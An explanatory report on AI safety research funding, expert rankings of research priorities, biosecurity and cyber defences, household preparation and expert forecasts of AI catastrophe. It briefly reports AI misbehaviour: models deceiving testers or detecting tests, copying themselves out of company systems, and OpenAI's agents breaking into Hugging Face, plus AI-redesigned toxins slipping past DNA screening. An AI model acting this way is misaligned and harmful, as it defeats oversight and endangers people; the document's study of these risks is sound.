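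A government could use this ambiguity to overstate its spending on safety. The four security programmes make up two-thirds of the £621 million in Britain's itemised AI plan, so Britain could claim to give twice the one-third share that the *Science* article asked for. Protecting a hospital network from hackers is worthwhile, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether a model is deceiving its testers. However, the article's own list includes resilience and ethical use, so its one-third share also covers a broader category than the AI Impacts definition.

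### What specialists would fund

For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research. Only 53 took part, about 10%, between December 2024 and March 2025. Each rated the areas they knew on two scales from 1 to 5:

- **Importance:** whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
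- **Tractability:** whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The score is the average importance multiplied by the average tractability, so the maximum is 25. Multiplying penalises an area that does badly on either scale. The researchers ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both:

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Raters |
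|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
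| 74 | Why oversized models still learn well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
| 75 | Which solutions training methods favour | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Practical testing and monitoring ranked highest, and general theory of machine learning ranked lowest. The exact order means little, because the top area would have fallen to sixth place if one of the three people who rated its importance had given it a 3 instead of a 5. The results for monitoring agents (nine raters) and detecting hidden abilities (16 raters) are more reliable, and the raters in each area largely agreed.

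The 29 unranked areas were left out because too few people rated them, not because they scored badly. They include every area under privacy, fairness, ethics and accountability, probably because most respondents came from machine learning and computer science. They also include tests of how well AI can automate AI research, the ability that prompted most of the calls for pacing in 2026, so a funder who relied only on the ranking would miss those tests.

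The ranking also depends on the $10 million in the question. Controlling who can get access to a model scored 4.75 for importance, joint second in the table above, but only 2.75 for tractability, so it came 44th. Preventing a model from copying itself out of a company's systems came 58th for the same reason. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such security problems need larger programmes lasting several years. In early 2025 they offered this as a long-term suggestion, but a foundation with $1 billion to spend in a year can now afford some of these programmes, and it shouldn't use a ranking designed for $10 million grants.

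The Singapore Consensus takes a different approach. More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed to the first version, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), followed a meeting in May 2026 and has contributors from 13 countries, among them staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. It divides the field into four areas:

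- assessing risks
- building trustworthy systems
- controlling systems in use
- making society more resilient

Resilience became a separate area in 2026 because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. Other priorities respond to the past year's problems. They include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, safeguards that are hard to remove from open-weight models, and ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems.

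This list overlaps a good deal with the top of the 2025 ranking, which is mildly reassuring because the methods were so different. But the contributors didn't rank the areas or say how much to spend on each, and a list that more than 100 people can accept tends to include everyone's project. It is therefore more useful for finding gaps in a research programme than for deciding what to cut.

### Why agreement comes easily

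Hardly anyone argues for spending less on safety research. The research doesn't restrict companies, which can use the results to make products that customers trust, and it provides grants for academics. People who think catastrophe is likely and people who mainly worry about unreliable chatbots can both expect it to help with their concerns. Even people who oppose all regulation can favour research as an alternative to it.

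Some of the supporters also stand to benefit, since AI researchers who answer these surveys are judging whether society should prioritise a branch of their own field. In the 2025 survey, 52 of 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a strong signal for funders, but respondents were rating areas in which they had expertise, and few specialists think their own subject is unimportant or intractable.

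The main weakness of such questions is that respondents don't have to give anything up. In the AI Impacts survey, they could say "more" without taking computing from customers or delaying a model. Another part of the survey came closer to a real choice. Respondents read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents generally didn't think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. This result concerns only one safety problem, but it suggests that support weakens when safety has to compete with other work.

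More research may also be a poor substitute for using what researchers already know. The Singapore Consensus says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to adopt them. For sexual abuse images, the science is fairly mature, and the main obstacle is getting companies to use it. A government that funds a laboratory but doesn't require any safeguards may have chosen a cheaper but less useful measure.

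### Is money or skilled people the limit?

If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing, the extra $1.25 billion that foundations expect to give in 2026 would pay for 2,500 more people. Training specialists takes years, so the field would struggle to find that many in one year. Some of the new money will probably go to weaker projects or raise the salaries of people already working on safety.

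Higher salaries might draw more skilled people into safety research. Of the 31 respondents who favoured the highest-ranked kinds of work in 2025, five said the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for top talent. AI companies can pay far more than a university, so skilled people may exist but work on something else. Money can also buy computing power, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest using AI models to speed up safety research. As models take over more of this work, the shortage of people should matter less and the shortage of computing power more.

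Grant-makers are scarce as well. The OpenAI Foundation has two people to give away $250 million, or $125 million per person, compared with about $14 million per person at Coefficient Giving. With so few staff, a funder has to make very large grants or rely on other people's judgement. Outside researchers may also need access to unreleased models, which a foundation can't buy for them if the company refuses.

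The source of the money is also a problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, for all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their stock market listings. Independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend partly on their share prices. If those prices fell, a research group could have to close in the middle of a project, and a foundation whose wealth consists of AI shares has a reason to avoid findings that would lower their value. Public money would help with both problems, but overall US federal funding for science is due to fall in 2027.

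### Does safety research speed up AI?

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer, began partly as safety research, but it then helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT, which intensified the race between companies. One respondent in the 2025 survey had a similar worry about the top-ranked area, because knowing which abilities will emerge as models grow could help companies build those abilities.

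Some safety research also makes dangerous models arrive sooner, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much sooner. Suppose a project would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 4% but bring dangerous models forward by a month. If a month of everyone else's safety work cuts the chance by 1%, the project is still well worth funding. If the project brought the models forward by six months, it would do more harm than good.

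Spillovers can be good for society in other ways. The Singapore Consensus presents research on reliable agents as a way to speed up their adoption, since businesses hesitate to use agents they can't trust. This is a clear benefit to somebody worried about accidents, but somebody worried about loss of control may see it as a drawback, because higher sales would fund stronger models.

Spillovers also make a minimum share hard to enforce. A company could meet a one-third minimum by relabelling work on reliable coding agents as safety research, without changing the work itself. Inspectors can tell whether a data centre is training a model or running one for customers, but Gan points out that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. Funders can partly avoid the problem by favouring work that adds little to a model's abilities, such as independent tests for weapons knowledge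 or protection against theft. They could also require companies to publish their safety results, so that the whole field at least benefits from whatever the companies count as safety research.

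## How should public services and households prepare?

Better safety research could take years to produce results, and until then governments and households need ways to limit the harm when safeguards fail. Many of these measures would also help against natural epidemics, ordinary hackers and recessions, so the case for them depends less on forecasts about AI than the case for a pause does.

### Can AI help a novice make a virus?

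Biological defences are more urgent if AI makes it much easier to produce a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of this from the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. For eight weeks, they worked without guidance on five tasks, such as growing cells, that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

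Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did a little better on the smaller steps: about 69% grew cells successfully, against 55% of the others, though chance could explain that gap. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

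The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and the novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI gives no help, but fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't give novices the skills of a virologist. Today's models are much stronger, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

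The trial suggests that in 2025 a lack of practical skill held novices back more than chatbot filters did, since most failed even when the chatbots had no filters. Filters may matter more for trained biologists who can spot a model's mistakes. Governments could repeat the trial with each generation of models to find out when a lack of skill starts to matter less.

The organisers also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and ready-made DNA. A real attacker would have to obtain both, which gives society a chance to intervene without relying on AI companies.

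### Checking DNA orders

Laboratories order custom DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, its staff can ask what the DNA is for, refuse the order or alert the authorities.

The United States first issued voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders in 2010. The White House OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) encouraged companies to screen orders, and researchers with federal life-science funding were to buy only from companies that did. It also covered benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, which left future screening policy uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening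 Policies* (2026).

Even a clear funding rule would have a large gap, because an attacker with private money could use a company that doesn't screen. A June 2026 open letter therefore called for mandatory screening. Its signatories included life scientists, security experts and former White House officials, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

Voluntary screening has clear weaknesses. In a test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. AI could make such disguises more effective. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI-redesigned versions of toxins could get past screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Screening can therefore improve, but it will probably always miss something.

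Screening is also fairly cheap. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Such estimates depend on how likely the analysts think an attack is. If the benefits are proportional to that likelihood, they would still cover the cost of screening unless the analysts overestimated the likelihood by a factor of more than 3.5. ARI campaigns for mandatory screening, so it had a reason to choose a favourable estimate.

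### Spotting an outbreak early

Among the security practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 25 answered an optional section on chemical and biological weapons. Most were specialists in weapons of mass destruction. They chose the one use of AI that would most reduce these threats:

| Use of AI | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance and early warning | 36% | 9 |
| Screening of DNA orders | 20% | 5 |
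| Faster development of drugs and vaccines | 20% | 5 |
| Other answers | 24% | 6 |

Only four more people chose surveillance than the next most popular option. The question was also about uses of AI, and companies can screen DNA orders without AI, so a respondent could have chosen surveillance and still thought mandatory screening was more important.

In disease surveillance, laboratories read the genetic material in sewage or hospital samples, and software flags anything dangerous, unfamiliar or spreading fast. This works whether an outbreak began naturally or with a pathogen someone made. If infections double every three days, spotting an outbreak 12 days sooner means acting four doublings earlier, for example at 1,000 infections instead of 16,000.

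There is good evidence that monitoring sewage can work for a known disease. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered vaccinations to children aged one to nine before anyone was known to be paralysed. A new virus would be harder to detect and contain, because the software might not recognise it and no vaccine would be ready.

### Patching software and planning for failure

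Defenders have to find a software flaw, write a fix and get every affected organisation to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. AI can speed up the first two steps, but it also helps attackers. Of the 42 practitioners who answered the cybersecurity section of the same survey, 70% put attacks that outpace defenders among their top three concerns.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows why installing security updates matters. Microsoft had released a fix about two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. The attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health trusts, and NHS England, which runs the country's health service, estimated that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments.

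Installing updates faster also carries risk. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital operations. Organisations should try an update on a few machines first, but small organisations may have nobody to do this. One respondent thought the highest-risk targets were "under-resourced operators of essential services", such as water and rural power companies. Paying for a shared team to maintain these operators' systems may help more than paying for another tool to find flaws.

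An emergency plan for AI incidents would set out who can disconnect a system, whom to call at the company that made it, and how to keep working without it. Scientists at the Venice dialogue recommended such preparations, and the security practitioners also rated them highly. When WannaCry struck, the health department had a plan for a cyberattack but hadn't tested it locally, and some staff coordinated by WhatsApp because their email was down. A plan needs rehearsals, including some with both the AI system and email unavailable.

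### Helping people who lose their jobs

Governments can replace some of a displaced worker's income, pay for training, or top up the wages of workers who take lower-paid jobs. Economists have fairly good evidence on the last two.

In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of training for jobs that local employers wanted to fill. Participants' earnings rose by 14–39% in the year after training. The programmes selected applicants carefully, so training open to everyone might raise earnings less. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied an American programme that temporarily made up part of older workers' lost wages. People eligible for it returned to work sooner and earned more in total.

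Both measures depend on workers having other jobs to move into. If AI weakened demand for most kinds of work at once, income support would matter more than training.

Governments may also have little warning. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, its co-founder Benjamin Todd imagines an AI that can do 0.5% of a job and gets eight times better each year. It can do 4% of the job after one year, 32% after two, and almost all of it after three. This is only an illustration, but it is a good argument for benefits that rise automatically with unemployment, since lawmakers might need a year to agree on a new programme.

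### Official advice to households

None of the surveys above measured how many experts support specific advice to households, so the best available guide is how well similar steps have worked against fraud, power cuts and job losses.

Official advice on AI mostly concerns fraud. The FBI received more than 9,000 complaints involving AI in the first seven months of 2025, according to Deltaplex News' *FBI Warns of Rising Holiday Scams Driven by AI*. That count excludes victims who didn't report the crime or never realised the criminal had used AI. The FBI suggests that families protect themselves by agreeing on a secret word, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). If someone gets a panicky call that seems to be from a relative, the Federal Trade Commission recommends hanging up and calling the relative back, according to MPR News' *That panicky call from a relative?* (2023).

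Both steps should keep working as voice cloning improves, because neither depends on hearing a difference. The FBI's tip to look for small flaws in images and videos will probably become less useful. In a 2023 experiment by Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London, listeners recognised fake speech only 73% of the time, and the fakes have improved since. People should also be suspicious of callers who claim to be officials. The FBI has warned that criminals impersonate its staff and use AI-generated videos to target people who have already lost money to fraud.

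Short lessons about fraud seem to help. Jeremy Burke and colleagues found in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (2022) that a brief video or text made people less likely to fall for fraudulent investments. The effect faded, but lasted at least six months if people got a reminder. Families might likewise practise using their secret word once or twice a year.

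The evidence on account security is stronger. Google reported in 2019 that a code sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, but only 76% of attacks aimed at specific people. Physical security keys stopped every attack of both kinds. AI makes it easier to tailor an attack to one person, so keys are worth buying for email and bank accounts that accept them.

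For any emergency, the US government recommends storing several days of food, about four litres of water per person per day, a torch and a battery-powered radio. The European Commission suggests enough supplies for 72 hours. A 2016 review by Tara Heagele found little evidence that these kits save lives, but a few days of food that the family will eat anyway costs almost nothing. Knowing how to use the equipment may matter as much as having it. During the Texas power cuts of February 2021, 19 people died of carbon monoxide poisoning, which can happen when people run generators or burn charcoal indoors.

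### What economists suggest about skills and savings

Economists usually advise households to keep some savings they can access easily, and even small amounts help. The Urban Institute found in 2016 that American families with $250–$749 in savings were less likely to be evicted or miss a housing payment after losing income than families with less saved. Families who save may differ in other ways, so the savings probably explain only part of the gap.

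Economic theory could, however, support saving less for the long term. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that people who expect either great wealth or an early death have less reason to save. But someone who expects AI to take their job and make only other people rich has more reason to save.

Learning both technical and social skills has been a good investment so far. David Deming showed in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction had grown as a share of US employment since 1980. The economist Alex Imas expects that as people get richer, demand will grow for "relational" jobs, which customers want a human to do.

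The effect of AI on a particular job is harder to predict. Todd points out that radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so even good image recognition hasn't replaced them. Cash machines halved the number of tellers each bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches and employed more tellers for another 20 years, until online banking reduced the need for branches. A worker might therefore do well for years in a job that AI partly automates, then have to leave it quickly. Learning to use AI tools at work is useful during those years but may not save the job.

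### What writers on AI risk suggest

Writers on AI risk give bolder advice and often contradict each other. In *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, John-Clark Levin (2026) tells people in their 30s or younger that they will usually be better off spending a dollar now than after 2050, because everyone will be richer by then if AI goes well, and they may be dead if it goes badly. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, Todd (2024) instead recommends large savings in case wages collapse.

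Zvi Mowshowitz's *Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) also favours saving and warns against living as if there were no normal future. Mowshowitz recalls that employees of RAND, the institute that planned for nuclear war, didn't save for retirement because they didn't expect to live that long, but the war they feared never came.

They also disagree about debt. Todd suggests that long-term loans at fixed rates may benefit borrowers during an AI boom. Mowshowitz advises against heavy borrowing, except for a mortgage, because borrowers will still have to repay the money if the boom comes late.

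Jeff Kaufman (2024), in *Personal AI Planning*, expects serious changes soon and works on detecting pathogens, but mostly plans for an ordinary future. Kaufman argues that personal choices matter most if AI is no more disruptive than the internet, because they won't matter much if everyone becomes rich or dies. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also considers severe but survivable events, such as an AI-enabled pandemic or cyberattack. It suggests spending about a week and a few hundred pounds on preparations, then returning to the work of preventing disasters. One cheap step, which Levin recommends, is to keep copies of irreplaceable photos and documents on a drive that isn't connected to the internet.

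Todd also wants more people to work on AI risk, and thinks some could switch within months by taking a short course, talking to people in the field and applying widely. Organisations need managers, accountants and communicators as well as engineers. Todd gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, a philosophy student who came to lead AI policy at a British think tank. Her success doesn't show how likely others are to succeed, and Todd acknowledges that many of these jobs are very competitive. A cautious person could apply before resigning. People who stay in their jobs can donate instead, for example to organisations that test AI models.

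Political action may be the better choice for someone worried about jobs. The Argument argues that whether AI creates a permanent underclass will depend little on who started using AI tools in 2025 or 2026. A government could tax the winners and pay everyone an income, which no household can arrange for itself. One voter has little influence, but contacting lawmakers can work. In 2009, a study by Daniel Bergan found that emails from the public made New Hampshire state legislators more likely to support a smoke-free workplace bill. A frontier AI bill would probably be harder to influence, because the companies can afford to lobby too.

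The most expensive advice is to relocate. Todd recommends a safe place outside the cities, and citizenship of a country likely to control the wealth from AI, such as the United States or a close ally. A house in the countryside could help in a pandemic or a long power cut, but rural residents often live farther from hospitals and specialist jobs. Moving for citizenship makes sense only if AI produces enormous wealth, a few countries capture it, and they share it with all their citizens.

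### Which steps depend on the forecast?

The table grades the advice by the evidence from other fields. The steps at the top are sensible whatever happens with AI, while those at the bottom are bets on particular forecasts:

| Step | Evidence from other fields | When it pays off |
|---|---|---|
| Security keys for important accounts | Strong | Whatever happens |
| Calling back, secret family word | Moderate for fraud education, little on secret words | Whatever happens |
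| Emergency savings | Moderate | Whatever happens, unless money stops mattering |
| Several days of supplies, offline copies of files | Weak for supplies, but both are cheap | In any outage or disaster |
| Social skills | Moderate, from past job markets | Unless AI replaces nearly all work |
| Political action | Some, from small experiments | If lawmakers can still change the outcome |
| Changing career to work on AI risk | Weak | If the risk is high and the person finds a useful job |
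| Borrowing to invest | Weak | Only if a boom comes before the debt is due |
| Saving less for retirement | Weak | Only if AI soon brings abundance or death |
| Moving to the countryside or another country | Weak | Only in particular disasters or political outcomes |

The forecast affects even sensible advice, such as keeping emergency savings. Suppose a couple has $12,000 and wants to spend it on a family trip. They would pay $1,000 to avoid postponing the trip for five years. If AI changes their work slowly, both keep their jobs. If AI changes it quickly, one of them is out of work for eight months and they fall $1,500 short each month, or $12,000 in total. Without savings, they would have to borrow that money at 22% and repay it over three years, which would cost about $4,500 in interest.

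| Choice | Cost if change is slow | Cost if change is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Take the trip now | Nothing extra | $4,500 in interest |
| Keep the money for five years | $1,000 in disappointment | $1,000 in disappointment |

If the chance of fast change is *p*, taking the trip now costs $4,500 × *p* on average. Keeping the money is better when this is more than $1,000, or when *p* is above about 22%.

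Levin's forecast would change the answer. If there were also a 10% chance that the couple would die before they could go, waiting would cost them about another $1,200 on average, so they should keep the money only if the chance of losing a job was close to 50%. But if they had another $12,000 in the bank, they wouldn't need to borrow in either scenario and could take the trip now. Levin also endorses an emergency fund, so it makes sense to build one first and then decide how much to risk on a forecast.

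## Do specialists expect these measures to work?

A measure can fail because nobody carries it out properly, or because it does little even when people carry it out well. The chance that it works is therefore the product of two probabilities:

chance of success = chance of good implementation × chance of success given good implementation

The surveys in this section differ in how far they assume that measures will be implemented well, which affects how optimistic specialists appear. Suppose a specialist thinks competent audits would have an 80% chance of preventing a certain accident, but that there is only a 25% chance the audits will be competent. The overall chance of success is then 20%. This specialist would look optimistic in a survey that covered only the first number and pessimistic in one that covered only the second. In the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, up to 87% of respondents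 thought audits would reduce a given risk, but they had been asked to assume good implementation.

### Two forecasts for 2030

The most detailed forecasts come from a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, published in June 2026. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists from 37 countries answered three rounds of questions. The study covered 24 risks, ranging from biased decisions and fraud to weapons and AI that pursues its own goals. For each risk they knew well, the specialists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

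Specialists estimated the chance of catastrophe from AI risks under business as usual, with no new measures against those risks, and under pragmatic mitigations. Their average estimate was at least 10% for 18 risks under business as usual. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for only five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

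The paired averages show how much the specialists expected mitigation to achieve:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

So the specialists expected reasonable efforts to remove roughly half the danger. For none of the 24 risks did the average fall below 5%.

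The largest relative reduction in the table is for competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which companies or countries release unsafe systems to get ahead. This is surprising, because a race is hard to stop unless rivals cooperate. The second scenario helps explain it by assuming that governments and organisations are already making an effort, which removes much of the difficulty. The same assumption should reduce "governance failure", another of the 24 risks, almost automatically.

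The risk of power centralisation fell less. One panellist called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are also the best placed to profit from it. Another expected cyberattacks to be a permanent part of AI risk. If they are right, safeguards inside a model will not be enough, and governments will also need tools such as competition law.

The reductions may also be less informative about particular risks than they seem. The average rating on the five-point harm scale fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk, although the risks have little in common. Perhaps many specialists lowered their first answer simply because the second scenario sounded better. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a larger fall may mean that a risk is easier to reduce, or only that its rating started higher and had further to fall.

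### What counted as a catastrophe

An event could meet the definition without causing a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including harm to democracy and privacy, so "authoritarian lock-in" or a "total surveillance state" also qualified. If an event could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech told the specialists to use the most severe level that applied.

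This makes the definition very broad. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so an AI accident of that size would count as a catastrophe on cost alone. A 12% chance of at least one such loss in five years is much easier to believe than a 12% chance of a million deaths. The published averages don't show which kind of catastrophe the specialists had in mind. A measure could look very successful if it prevented the expensive accidents but none of the ones that kill huge numbers of people.

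The researchers first tried a financial threshold of $10 billion for a catastrophe, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. The level below catastrophe stops at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

Some panellists questioned what they were measuring. One asked whether harm meant total harm or the difference from a world without AI. PPC Land, a trade news site, quotes another who pointed out that if 200 graphic designers each lost a year's pay of $50,000, the damage would exceed $1 million even if AI benefited society overall. A scale that counts only harm also ignores a mitigation's drawbacks, so banning AI from hospitals would score well even if it left patients worse off.

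The categories also overlap. An AI-designed virus could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and one disaster could set off another. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) therefore warns against combining the figures into a single probability. For example, if 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, calculating the chance of at least one as 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, would wrongly assume that the risks were independent.

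### How much the averages can bear

The panel was large for a Delphi study, but only some of the specialists rated each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks had 84 raters, competitive dynamics 68 and environmental harm 34. The 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and 12% to 25% for power centralisation, so the order of the top risks is uncertain. The number of risks that stay above 10% after mitigation is also uncertain, because the five that do are all at 11% or 12%.

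An average can also hide a split. If 80 of 100 specialists put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other 20 put it at 85%, the average is 21%, which none of them gave. The panel's averages may hide a similar split, because Saeri and colleagues report that its members disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

The researchers have records of inviting 826 people, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks. Each person rated only the risks in their own field, which are probably the ones that worry them most. About 79% came from Europe or North America. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company and 12 in government, so few would have to carry out the mitigations themselves.

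These weaknesses probably affect the forecast levels of risk more than the forecast reduction. Someone who exaggerates the danger may do so in both scenarios, so the bias would partly cancel out in the comparison. But it would not cancel out if people who worry about AI also have more faith in regulation.

The researchers compare a 10% chance of catastrophe with the rules for dams, which would treat that risk as intolerable. The comparison is a useful reminder of how little risk other industries may impose on the public. But engineers can inspect a dam and study the records of thousands of others, whereas these percentages are opinions about events with little or no precedent. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, was more cautious when Burnham asked him about the findings for *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. He said the team was not claiming that these things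 would definitely happen.

### Whom the panel held responsible

The specialists rated how responsible each of seven groups was for dealing with each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose AI typically scored 4 or 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. The public typically scored 2 or 3, although it was among the groups rated most vulnerable to the risks. Companies that supply chips, computing or data scored comparatively low on both responsibility and vulnerability.

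One panellist compared AI with social media, where users share false stories but the platforms are the best place to intervene. Another countered that a knife maker held responsible for stabbings would end up selling blunt knives. Most of the panel was closer to the first view, which favours measures aimed at developers over those aimed at users.

In the study, "responsible" covered those who ought to act, those able to act and those who cause the harm, so a company could score highly for any of these reasons. Even so, the study's web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, presents stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination as implications the experts point to, although the researchers drew those conclusions themselves.

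### Can institutions deliver?

American security practitioners came closer to judging particular measures when Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had them rate six kinds of measure against catastrophic risk. They rated testing highest and international coordination lowest. A government can test a model if one company hands it over, but a treaty needs rivals to agree and then comply. The practitioners may therefore have rated coordination low because they doubt a treaty will happen, not because they think a working one would be useless.

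Other answers support this reading. The three causes that practitioners most often blamed for weak defences against AI threats were all institutional failures: slow responses (59%), laws and regulations (48%) and coordination between government and companies (38%). Asked whether operators could notice that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour, 48% said this depended entirely on implementation, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible.

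Foreign policy specialists are even more pessimistic. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which collected 362 responses between April and June 2026. More than 80% expected international AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035. Only 5% expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep pace with AI.

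The 80% figure counts everyone who placed governance on the fragmented side of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, including people who saw it as nearly balanced. The median answer was much more pessimistic than that, at 29 out of 100 for coherence. On institutions, 5% expected success, but the other 95% did not all expect failure, because the Council on Foreign Relations' questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, included a middle option, "neither lagging nor keeping pace".

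A third result has been misreported. Respondents rated how much each of seven events would shift their expectations if it happened within three years. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and more than 70% thought the same of a binding treaty. Respondents weren't asked which trigger was most likely, and could give both answers without expecting either event. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* says more than 70% consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change.

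A sizeable minority did not expect a binding treaty to make governance more coherent, even if countries adopted it. This is odd, because such a treaty is almost by definition more coherent governance, but perhaps they thought countries would ignore it. A treaty could also concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands, as 43% expected. That might make the rules easier to enforce but add to the power centralisation that worried the Delphi panel.

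Respondents were also divided over how widely frontier AI development will spread. About 46% expected it to stay concentrated in a few organisations, and 54% expected it to spread to more. Licensing dozens of developers around the world would be much harder than licensing five, so some of the disagreement about whether a measure will work may come from different expectations about how many developers there will be.

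The council recruited respondents from its own members and partner institutes, and 84% of those who gave a location were in North America. Only 39% of respondents rated their knowledge of AI technology as 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 73% for international relations, so they are probably better able to judge whether governments will cooperate than whether a safeguard will work. They also answered before the public learned of the summer's break-ins. The United States and China have since agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which is consistent with the idea that accidents lead governments to cooperate, but one agreement is weak evidence.

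### Favouring a measure that falls short

About six in ten of the security practitioners wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, even though the group rated international coordination last. These views are consistent, because a measure can be worth having even if it isn't enough.

Suppose a reporting rule costs companies $250 million over five years and cuts the chance of a $100 billion accident from 10% to 9.5%. That leaves 95% of the danger, so anyone asked whether the rule will solve the problem should say no. They should still vote for it, because it prevents $500 million of expected damage, twice what it costs.

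Measures that are inadequate on their own can also be effective in combination. If DNA screening, safety filters and disease surveillance would each stop half of all biological attacks, a specialist would be right to call each one inadequate. But if they fail independently, only one attack in eight would get past all three. More would get through if the measures tend to fail together, for instance because the same skilled attacker can beat them all.

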